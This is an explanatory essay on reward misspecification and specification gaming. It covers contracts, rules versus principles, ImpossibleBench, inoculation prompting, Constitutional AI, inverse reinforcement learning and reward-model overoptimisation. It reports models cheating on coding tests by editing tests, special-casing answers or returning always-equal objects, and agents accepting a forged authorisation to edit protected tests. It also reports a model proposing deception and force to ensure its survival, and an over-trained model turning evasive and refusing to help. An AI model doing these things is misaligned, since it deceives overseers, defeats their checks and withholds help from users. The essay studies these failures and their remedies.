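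A faulty scorer would also mislead a program that follows a list of instructions. A program with the rule "stop when the Oracle is next to you" would stop next to a hallucinated Oracle too, but it would hardly ever meet one, because none of its rules would send it looking for yellow mould. An optimiser searches for whatever raises the score, and that can include a fault in the scorer. So these cases are evidence against strongly optimising any score that a fallible program computes, even if the formula on paper is perfect.

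A system can also *learn a different goal* from the one its reward describes. Suppose the tidying robot trains in a hundred houses, each with the toy box under a window, and is rewarded for toys in the box, with no scoring errors. Carrying toys to the box and carrying them to the window earn the same reward in these houses, so the reward can't determine which policy the robot learns. If it learns the second, then in a house with the box in the hall it will pile the toys under the window and earn nothing. The robot's formula was already right, but its training needed more varied houses. A better formula would have helped the boat, which earned more than it would have by racing.

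This cause probably also contributed to the cheating METR observed. A model earns no reward during METR's tests, so METR treats cheating there as evidence of what earned rewards in training. On one programming task, o3 often tried to read the answers from a file although METR had given it none. This gained it nothing and looks more like a habit from training than a response to the scorer at hand. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured a rise in cheating outside coding, which also suggests a habit from training. However, the evidence is indirect because outsiders can't inspect the training. METR also thinks models may treat some tests as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

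If that account is right, the models learned to cheat from faulty scorers in training, then cheated where no reward was at stake. Correcting the formula afterwards wouldn't remove the habit without more training. Unlike a conventional program, which carries out the list its programmer wrote, a language model can fail in this way even when it receives a list of instructions, because training also shaped how it responds to them.

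## Do instructions and written principles work better than formulas?

A household robot that only follows a list of instructions has no reason to search for a flaw in its scorer. But the list has to cover every situation the robot meets. Even "take the mug to the kitchen" is only right if nobody is drinking from the mug, there is no wasp in it and the kitchen floor isn't wet with varnish. Exceptions for these cases would need their own exceptions. For example, the robot should probably cross the wet varnish if the mug holds medicine that somebody urgently needs.

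John McCarthy, who proposed the advice taker, later called this the *qualification problem*. An ordinary rule holds only under certain conditions, and no finite list contains them all. A careful programmer might foresee the wet varnish and write a rule for it, but probably wouldn't foresee the wasp.

### What a hired worker adds to the contract

People have the same difficulty when they instruct one another. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing a reward function to drafting a contract. Economists' ideal is the *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that sets what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall short of it. Even an order that looks complete, such as 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves conditions unstated. Neither side would expect delivery if a hurricane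 had destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas were rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for errors in rewards:

| Why contracts have gaps | The counterpart in a reward function |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Side effects that the designer didn't foresee |
| Working out and drafting terms is expensive | So is engineering |
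| A court couldn't observe or verify some facts | No known method can make a machine learn some rewards |
| The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | The designers expect to revise the reward |
| A judge will fill the gap if there is a dispute | Somebody else will complete the reward later |

They use the comparison to argue that wrong rewards are common and largely unavoidable. But a contract is also a list of duties, so the left-hand column applies directly to instructions. The last two rows describe gaps that a sensible person leaves on purpose, because it can be more efficient to decide later, with better information.

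Contracts still work fairly well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to the robot that has to move boxes across a room with a vase in the way, and replace it with a hired worker. Her contract pays her for each box and doesn't mention vases, but she walks round the vase. Human contracts contain *implied terms*, which courts and customs supply. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose the job or her reputation, or feel guilty. The robot has only its reward function, without implied terms or consequences like these to supplement it.

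Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the reward function. They don't think designers can build the norms in as another list, because the right treatment of a vase depends too much on the situation. The boxes might contain medical equipment for injured people, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the injured people might believe that breaking it will anger the gods and delay their recovery.

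When they wrote this, no machine could work out such things from a brief instruction, but language models now often can. However, the worker also has something to lose by ignoring a norm, while a model may know about the norm without giving it any weight. OpenAI's o3 recognised that its plan for METR's graphics-chip task went against the user's intention.

The economics of contracts also gives a reason to prefer instructions to a strong incentive. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when only part of a job is easy to measure, strongly rewarding that part draws effort away from the rest. If a school pays its teachers by test results, they will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car might likewise need a weaker reward for speed than its designers could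 give it, so that it still does things that are hard to score, such as making room for other drivers.

The comparison is limited because a teacher on a fixed salary is still guided by the job description and by their own wish to teach well. A reinforcement learner has no such wish, and it learns nothing if every action gets the same reward.

### Rules as the edge of what is allowed

Rules fail differently when they constrain an optimiser. Suppose the tidying robot has to finish as fast as it can, and a rule limits its noise to 50 decibels. If working faster is louder, the robot will run at 50 decibels all evening. The family may have chosen 50 as a level they could tolerate briefly. A robot that follows a fixed procedure might reach it only twice a night, and the family would never find out that the limit was too high.

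In *Learning From Learning Machines*, LaCroix and Bengio (2020) make this argument about companies as well as machines. A company maximises profit within the law. If repealing some law would raise its profit, the company must already have been operating at the limit of that law, and LaCroix and Bengio take corporate lobbying as evidence that this is common. For linear problems, it is a theorem that if a best solution exists, there is one at a corner of the permitted region, where several constraints meet. They admit that this doesn't hold for every problem. Where it does, any small error in a rule matters, because the optimiser's solution lies at the limit the rule sets.

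So a plain list of rules typically fails because it doesn't cover some situation, as with the sock, whereas a formula typically fails because the machine exploits it, as with the toy box. When rules restrict an optimiser, it can exploit the gaps in them too.

LaCroix and Bengio recommend broader principles, such as "do no harm", which people interpret case by case. Their main evidence is the success of deep learning over hand-written rules in translation, image recognition and Go. Many neural networks compute a function made up of flat pieces, so in theory somebody could rewrite the network as a list of rules, one for each piece. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, which would make the list unmanageably long. LaCroix and Bengio think morality resembles skills such as translation, since people often recognise wrong conduct without being able to state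 a rule for it.

They also point to the law. On a Canadian motorway with a limit of 100 kilometres an hour, people generally accept driving about 10 faster. A driver stopped at 115 may accept it, but one stopped at 102 will feel badly treated. They add that accounting standards in the United States are mainly rules that a firm can apply without looking at the context. Canadian standards are principles, so that accounts record the substance of a transaction and not only its form.

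This argument shows that short rules describe intuitive skills badly, but not that a broad principle can withstand an optimiser, since engineers trained the successful networks on explicit scores. The motorway example doesn't show that either, because drivers who know the convention can treat 110 as the limit. A principle enforced by a judge also has a boundary, where the judge's tolerance ends, and an optimiser can find it with enough trial and error. But a judge who notices the abuse can move the boundary without waiting for someone to rewrite the rule.

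Principles also take more work to apply. LaCroix and Bengio acknowledge that a program can check whether somebody has followed a precise rule, while checking whether they have followed a principle takes human judgement. They also grant that clear rules make officials' decisions more consistent and less open to corruption.

### A prompt can fail both ways

A prompt, the text that a user gives a language model, is an instruction. But an AI agent with tools doesn't execute it line by line. It searches for a way to get the job done. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, argue that this makes the prompt a proxy objective:

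$$I \;\rightarrow\; P \;\rightarrow\; \text{solution}$$

Here I is the user's intention and P is the prompt. The intention includes requirements the user never stated and alternatives the user has already rejected, along with the reasons for rejecting them. P omits much of this. The agent then chooses the plan that satisfies P with the least effort, which may be one the user would have refused.

An agent asked to "maximise test coverage" (the share of a program's lines that the tests run) can satisfy the request with tests that run every line and check nothing. The user didn't say that the tests should detect errors, and the agent exploits this gap. Belenky and colleagues propose asking, for each case of cheating, what the task left unspecified that made cheating the best response.

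That would be useful, but the comparison assumes that the agent optimises the prompt. A prompt doesn't come with a score, and language models usually carry out everyday requests as the user meant them. The comparison fits better when something alongside the prompt produces a score, such as a set of tests. The comparison also can't explain cases where the user states clearly what matters and the agent does the opposite.

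### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks in which the written instructions conflict with the score. They took tasks from two established collections, LiveCodeBench (short, self-contained problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects), and changed the tests so that no correct program could pass. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 isn't prime.

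In the "one-off" version, the researchers changed one expected answer. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added another that contradicted it. A language model wrote the changes. For SWE-bench, they threw out any altered test that the original solution or an empty one could pass.

The agents could read and edit the test files, though their instructions prohibited editing. They could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed. Any pass on such a task means that the agent violated the specification. An honest agent scores zero however capable it is, so this measure can distinguish cheating from failure, which *SpecBench* couldn't do.

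Zhong and colleagues worded their main instructions to discourage cheating. Under those instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

They then compared four wordings on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four forbade changing the tests.

- Wording A asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests.
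- Wording B asked it only to follow the specification.
- Wording C added that the agent should point out any flawed tests, and that a correct program matters more than passing them.
- Wording D told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape the code to pass.

With wording A or B, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of tasks. With wording D, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. The four wordings made no significant difference to how well models did on the original, solvable tasks.

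Cheating under A isn't clearly disobedience, because A contains two incompatible demands. B removes the demand to pass the tests, but it hardly helped. The agent still received reports of failed tests after each attempt, and it may have treated them as a score despite B's wording. D describes the agent's exact situation and what to do about it. Writing D required knowing in advance that some tests would be wrong, so its success doesn't solve the qualification problem. A user who hasn't foreseen the trouble will write something more like B.

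D also gave the agents an alternative, which was to stop and explain. In METR's tests, telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way or not to cheat made almost no difference. An instruction to stop and explain may work better because it makes honest failure acceptable.

Wording mattered less on the longer SWE-bench tasks. Under the strict instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting version's tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1, from the AI company Anthropic, cheated on 50%. When Zhong and colleagues used wording like B instead, those rates rose to 66% and 55%.

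Models cheated both by breaking the rule "Do not modify the tests" and by using methods the rule doesn't forbid. Claude models and the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder mostly broke it, editing the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 also used three methods that left the tests unchanged. They wrote programs that recognise a particular test and return the answer that passes it. They counted how often a test had called a function, so that the same question could get two different answers. And they returned objects that count as equal to anything.

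Changing the agents' environment often worked better than rewording their instructions. When the researchers hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored ordinary performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still cheat in other ways. Another change let agents end a task by flagging it for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

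### The same tasks with newer models

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) ran seven of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. She compared a wording close to D with a stricter one that explicitly put the tests outside the agent's scope and ruled out treating another agent's behaviour as permission. In some runs, the agent also read that another agent had edited the tests and had either received no penalty or had the change reversed as a violation. In others, it read a message authorising the edit, forged to look as if it came from the person in charge.

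The agents edited a protected test in 3 of about 200 valid runs, all with the forged message. Reports of another agent's behaviour never led to an edit. Wording had a larger effect on whether agents reported the problem to a person. The table compares the two wordings with the same limited set of tools, adding up all four kinds of run:

| Model | Reported to a person, stricter wording | Reported to a person, wording close to D |
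|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 of 25 runs | 6 of 28 runs |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15 of 26 runs | 0 of 17 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 28 runs | 0 of 14 runs |

The wording close to D told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test. Fable in particular tended to stop without first reporting the flaw. The instruction protected the tests but also made it less likely that anyone would be asked to repair them. Zhang treats the runs with the stricter wording as an archived baseline, so the comparison is descriptive and doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

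The 3 in 200 figure is not directly comparable with the 54% that GPT-5 scored. Every run in Zhang's experiment began with a message that the tests contradicted each other and that no change to the source code alone could satisfy them, whereas the agents in *ImpossibleBench* had to discover that. Zhang's main measure also counts only edits to the protected tests, so it misses methods such as returning an object that equals anything. With seven tasks and as few as two valid runs in some conditions, the experiment can show that these models often respect a clear boundary, but not how often they would cheat in ordinary work.

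The forged message shows a weakness of instructions that a fixed formula doesn't share. Instructions arrive as text from several people, sometimes including strangers, and the agent has to decide whose to follow. With limited tools, Sol rejected or ignored the forgery in all seven runs. With a full set of programming tools, which made editing easier, it accepted the forgery in two of seven runs.

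### Changing the instruction instead of the score

An instruction can also change what a model learns from a flawed score. The usual remedy for cheating is to improve the score until it matches the instructions, but *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) changes the training instructions to match the flawed score.

In a coding experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small language model on solutions that cheat. Each problem came with one visible test, and the solution passed it by returning the expected value without solving the problem. After this training, the model cheated on new problems. The researchers then trained another copy on the same solutions, but added to each problem a request for code that works only on the visible test and fails on other inputs. When given new problems without that request, this copy cheated less and solved more problems correctly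 than the first copy. With two of the four versions of the request, it even did better than the model had before training, although every training example was a cheat.

As with the robot that trained in houses where the toy box always stood under a window, the solutions fit two habits equally well, "cheat" and "cheat when asked to". Without any mention of cheating in the instruction, the model has to learn the first habit. If it is told to cheat, the second explains the examples just as well, and the model can still learn useful skills, such as writing working Python. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in another programming language, gave much worse results.

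Wichers and colleagues tried the method in three other settings. In the first, every restaurant review that mentioned ambience had a high score in the training data, and an instruction to favour such reviews prevented much of the resulting bias. In the second, a model learned to praise users whose mathematical solutions were always right, so it began to agree with wrong ones too, and most instructions to treat the user as correct reduced this habit. In the third, a model was trained on toxic online arguments, and most requests for a rude reply made it less toxic.

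They found a rough way to choose the wording. The more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the better it tends to protect the model from learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four experiments. But the method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "behave" to "respond" made it much less effective.

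All of this concerns *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates given answers. Wichers and colleagues left reinforcement learning, in which a model finds its own ways to cheat, to later work. On one data set, their method also made the model generally worse at following instructions. A model that has learned to cheat when asked may still cheat if someone asks it to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies for bad habits acquired in training can hide those habits until something in the context triggers them.

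The formula alone doesn't determine what training teaches. The same flawed examples can produce a model that cheats unprompted or one that mostly doesn't, depending on a sentence that isn't used to compute the score.

### One principle or many?

Written principles are instructions too, but they leave more to the model's judgment. Anthropic developed a method called *Constitutional AI* that trains a model with a written list of principles, the constitution. An AI system uses the constitution to judge answers. The older approach trains a model on large numbers of human choices between answers, which leaves the model's values implicit in those choices. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) identifies a document that people can read as one of the main differences between the two approaches.

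Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether a model needed a detailed document or could get by with roughly "do what's best for humanity". They had noticed that models trained on human choices avoided obviously harmful answers but still made subtler troubling statements. When asked what it would do if others might take away something essential to its survival, one model proposed secrecy, deception and force if necessary.

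They first wrote specific principles against five traits: a stated desire for power, for self-preservation, for self-replication, and for an identity of its own, and a taste for risk. Each trait got four principles. They generated questions that might bring the trait out, and had a language model write two answers to each. A second model, with 175 billion parameters, received the question, the two answers and one randomly chosen principle, and had to pick the better answer. Its probabilities for the two answers became training data for a *preference model*, which gives any answer a numerical score s. In the usual version of this method, the scores relate to the probability that answer A is better than answer B by

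$$P(A \text{ better than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If the judging model prefers A with a probability of 80%, training pushes the difference between the two scores towards ln 4, or 1.39.

For the general version, Kundu and colleagues replaced the specific principles with ones about the good of humanity and generated 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits. They then tested the preference models on nine sets of questions, most containing a thousand. Each question offered a harmless answer and at least one risky one. The specific principles did best, but the general ones came close on several traits. The general principles did worst on the desire for an identity, where the model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity.

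The general preference model was also better than one trained on human choices at recognising ordinary harmful answers, such as toxic ones or advice to break the law, although nobody had given it examples chosen for that purpose. It seems that a short principle, unlike a list of rules, can cover cases its writers didn't list.

The "single" principle was a set of nine questions for the judging model, such as which answer a person who deeply loves humanity would prefer, so the comparison isn't quite between one principle and many. Several questions were about whether the AI puts humanity ahead of its own interests, which comes close to naming self-preservation and the desire for power. The general version therefore gave the judging model some guidance on the traits in the test.

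It also worked only in the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. At 52 billion, the general principles were much less effective on the nine traits. A principle can be this short only if its reader already knows a great deal, just as "in place" could be short only because perception software gave it a meaning. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the model fills in "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour some perspectives over others, and that people may find this hard to see before they deploy the model. Kundu and colleagues themselves say that a much shorter constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model.

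These experiments are from 2023. Current models know far more, which should make general principles more usable, but it doesn't make it easier to inspect how a model interprets them. Anthropic has since published a new constitution, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec. Both are much longer documents that combine some firm prohibitions with principles the model has to interpret.

### Principles turn back into a score

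Kundu and colleagues also used the preference models as reward functions and trained language models to score well on them. This turned the constitution back into a formula, because the optimiser uses only the number s, not the sentence about humanity.

They trained three models from the same starting point. The first was scored on the general principles alone. The second was scored on those principles and on human judgements of which answers were helpful. The third was scored on the same human judgements and on the more specific constitution from Anthropic's earlier work, which targeted ordinary harmful answers.

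The model trained on the general principles alone improved for about 250 steps and then became evasive. When asked about protecting something essential to its survival, it recommended consulting trusted human experts and offered to help with simpler matters. A refusal rarely threatens humanity, so it scores well under the principles, just as the tidying robot scored well while ignoring the cat. Kundu and colleagues call this over-training and think the main cause is that the score had no term for helpfulness.

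Whether the evasive model counts as a success also depends on which measure is used. Kundu and colleagues scored how harmful conversations were estimated to be, and the evasive model was the most harmless of the three. They also asked people to compare pairs of answers and to mark down evasive ones when both were harmless. In those comparisons, the model did worse the longer it was trained.

Adding the judgements of helpfulness solved much of the problem. The second model was about as helpful as the third and nearly as harmless, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival. This shows that a general principle can work in training, but only as one term among others, and somebody still has to balance the terms. (The tests also measured what the models *said* about power, not what they would do with it. Kundu and colleagues are careful to make no claim that the models have desires.)

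When preparing the score for the third model, the researchers kept the judging model's probabilities on harmlessness between 40% and 60%, because earlier work had found that this improved behaviour. By the equation above, the target difference between two answers' scores is then at most ln 1.5, or about 0.41, however certain the judge is. This prevents any single verdict based on the constitution from dominating the score.

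A *rubric* makes it easier to see how principles become a formula. Suppose the family replaces "leave the room fit to live in" with a checklist: 3 points if the toys are away, 5 if nothing is broken, 2 if the cat is calm. A language model checks the room and marks each item, and the robot trains on the total. The family can now include "calm" without writing any perception software, which is an improvement over the original tidying formula. But they have again fixed how much an unbroken vase counts relative to tidy toys. Training also rewards the robot for making the cat look calm to the language model, perhaps by shutting it in a dark cupboard where it falls asleep.

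In practice, developers therefore often choose between mixtures of written principles and formulas. They can put principles in a prompt for the model to interpret each time, or use them to produce a training score, in which case the model learns whatever the judge rewards. A model that reads principles in a prompt has usually already been trained on scores, and may still have habits from that training, as o3 probably did in METR's tests.

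Fixed rules are still worth having where a program can check them and exceptions are rare. Sometimes the environment can also enforce them. For example, an agent can't edit a read-only file, however it interprets the instruction not to. Judgement is more useful where the situation is new, or where the rule's wording leaves an obvious loophole, as "do not modify the tests" did.

But an agent can wrongly apply any exception that judgement allows. In Zhang's experiment, the tests were faulty, and a person in charge might sensibly have authorised somebody to change them. Sol's two edits followed a claim that this authorisation had been given. A rule against ever editing the tests would have forbidden both edits, but it would also have forbidden edits that were genuinely authorised.

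## Can the right formula be learned from people instead of written?

People who can't write down what they want can often demonstrate it or recognise it. A machine might therefore learn the formula from what people do, or from which of two results they prefer. It might also treat a formula they have written as a clue to a better one.

### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means finding a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Suppose the tidying robot's designer doesn't know what penalty w to put on a broken vase. Under the tidying formula, reaching across the table is worthwhile only if the chance of breaking the vase is below 1/w. The robot watches the mother of the family do the same job. She walks round the table when reaching across would carry a 1% risk, so w must be above 100, much higher than the designer's original figure of 5. On another evening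 the vase is further away, the risk is 0.1%, and she reaches across, so w must be below 1,000.

This reasoning assumes that she never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, recount how later methods relaxed the assumption. The most common one, from 2008, supposes that people are "noisily rational", choosing each plan with a probability that grows exponentially with its value V:

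$$P(\text{plan}) \propto e^{V(\text{plan})}$$

At a risk of 1%, walking round is worth 0.9 × (0.01w − 1) more than reaching across. If the penalty w is 300, the difference is 1.8, and the mother should walk round about 86% of the time. If w is 5, she should do so only about 30% of the time. Seeing her walk round once is weak evidence for the higher penalty, but she is about 39,000 times as likely to walk round ten times in a row if w is 300 as she is if w is 5.

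A robot could copy a person's actions, but a reward learned from those actions carries over better to new surroundings and lets the robot do the job better than the person does.

The method goes wrong when people's mistakes aren't random. If the mother has never noticed that the table wobbles, she will reach across every evening, and the robot will become increasingly confident that she doesn't care about the vase. Researchers have built versions that allow for particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, but somebody has to know which bias to allow for.

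### A planner and its opposite

Many rewards explain the same behaviour even when people make no mistakes. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The robot can remove some of the rest by watching people in more situations, as it did on the second evening, but Armstrong and Mindermann found an ambiguity that no amount of watching can remove.

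They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a *planner*, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. The robot observes only the resulting policy π = p(R). Now define the opposite planner, −p, as one that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The mother who walks round the table may want the vase whole and plan sensibly, or she may want it broken and always pick the plan that serves her wishes worst. Both descriptions predict the same action in every situation, including those the robot hasn't seen yet. A robot that wrongly accepts the second description will try to help her by smashing the vase.

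Other pairs fit just as well but are almost trivial. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that produces the mother's policy whatever the reward. Another uses a reward of 1 for every action she would take and 0 for any other, which is also how a list of instructions can be turned into a reward.

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and show that it doesn't identify the right pair. Turning a pair into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs, so the two descriptions are about equally long in any reasonable programming language. The almost empty pairs are among the shortest that fit, because a program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce such a pair.

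They also argue that the pair most people would accept is longer than these, because it would have to separate taste from error in everything a person does. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct pair has to include the size of each such bias. People don't even agree on what counts as an error. Americans and Indians, for example, explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

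This second argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion only as a conjecture. The true pair could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behavior, just as the laws of physics may be long but still the shortest account of what physicists observe. The problem of the opposite planner remains either way, because a description and its opposite have about the same length.

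The opposite planner is easy to rule out if we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because no observation of behaviour can establish them. They point out that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share assumptions of this kind. They hope that a minimal set of these assumptions, together with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

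This seems a reasonable hope for the vase, but modest assumptions don't settle every case. Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every week. He may do it because he enjoys a few days of hope, or because he overestimates his chance of winning. He is broadly rational under both explanations, but a helpful machine should buy the ticket for him in the first case and tell him the odds in the second.

### Learning from comparisons

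Watching people works only for things that people can do. *Reward modelling* needs only their judgement of results, and developers have used it widely to train language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. The steps are:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. After many such choices, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a single score that predicts the choices.
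4. They then train the language model to write answers with high scores.

The third step normally uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the one that Constitutional AI applies to a model's choices, here with a number T for the amount of noise in people's choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)/T}}$$

With T = 1, this is the rule for noisily rational people choosing between two plans. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 82%. With T = 3, it drops to 62%. If the person picks B, training brings the two scores closer together.

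*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines which models of people's choices are *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited comparisons made according to the model would be enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Real data sets are limited, and real people don't choose exactly as the model predicts, so learned rewards contain errors.

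Some of these errors look absurd once optimisation exposes them. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a language model that steered every text towards a wedding party because its reward model scored weddings unusually highly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to favour answers containing apologies.

### The rise and fall of the true score

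In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), then at OpenAI, measured how far developers can optimize a system against a reward model before the results get worse. Measuring this with people would have taken an enormous number of judgements, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

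They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the change in the gold score followed these formulas:

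$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. With best-of-n, the gold score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, returning to its starting value at twice that distance and continuing to fall. A developer who looks only at the proxy's score will see continued improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, and report that it predicted the results well.

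Proxies that were larger or trained on more data led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size was barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Penalising the model for moving away from that point had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't raise the gold score it reached at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their settings.

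The design leaves out errors in human judgement, because the gold model's scores are true by definition. Gao and colleagues mention an example of such an error, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to *appear* to grasp a ball. They also thought their models too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could. The models that METR tested in 2025 and 2026 were capable of looking for flaws in a scorer, so the earlier results are better evidence that over-optimisation happens than of where it begins today.

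### Better data and newer models

Some newer methods leave out the reward model and train a language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well when GPT-4's verdicts were used in place of the true score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with much newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, built on Qwen3 models, had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any n.

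This peak rose with the number of comparisons M, but only in proportion to √(ln M). Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits almost as well, which would reduce the figure to 150 million. Under either fit, improving a reward model by collecting more comparisons soon requires a very large number of them. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

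In Aouad and colleagues' theory of this result, the amount of optimisation a proxy can usefully support also grows with the logarithm of M. Like Gao and colleagues, they took the labels from a model, and leave tests with human preferences to later work.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on new comparisons collected as the language model changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd ln k to the true score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but brings diminishing gains. It also reports that evaluators that reason more aren't necessarily harder to exploit.

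### The written formula as evidence

Like a written formula, a reward model gives a definite score to things that nobody considered when collecting the comparisons. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the machine treat the formula as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it.

A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target. She expects only dirt paths and grass along the way, so she writes a formula that gives +1 for the target, +0.1 for each square of dirt and −0.2 for each square of grass. Later the robot encounters lava, which her formula doesn't cover.

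The robot considers many possible intended objectives r*. For each, it works out how likely Alice would have been to write her formula r̂ if r* were what she wanted:

$$P(\hat r \mid r^*) \propto e^{kV}$$

Here V is the value, according to r*, of the behaviour that r̂ produces in the place Alice had in mind, and k measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into probabilities for each r*. An objective that favours grass becomes improbable, because Alice's formula would have produced behaviour that scores badly under it. But her yard had no lava, so her formula would have worked equally well there whatever she thought of lava. The robot ends up fairly sure what Alice thinks of grass, but completely unsure what she thinks of lava.

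Suppose the robot now has two paths to the target. The straight path crosses dirt, lava and dirt, and the detour crosses dirt, two squares of grass and dirt. The robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth +2, 0 or −2.

| Value of lava | Straight across | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| −2 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Worst case | −0.8 | 0.8 |

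A robot that takes the formula literally gives lava a value of 0 and drives into it. An uncertain robot that maximises the average value across the objectives it considers possible also drives into it, because the possibilities that lava is good and that it is bad cancel out. The robot has to be cautious as well as uncertain, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made theirs plan for the worst case among those objectives, which leads it to go around the lava.

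They tested this on small simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the area. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, and the method still worked with only raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to infer Alice's objective from behaviour planned on those labels, which made it harder to work out what to be unsure about. In another test, two sensors had always agreed in training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The boat in the lagoon had a similar problem, since points and winning usually go together in a race.

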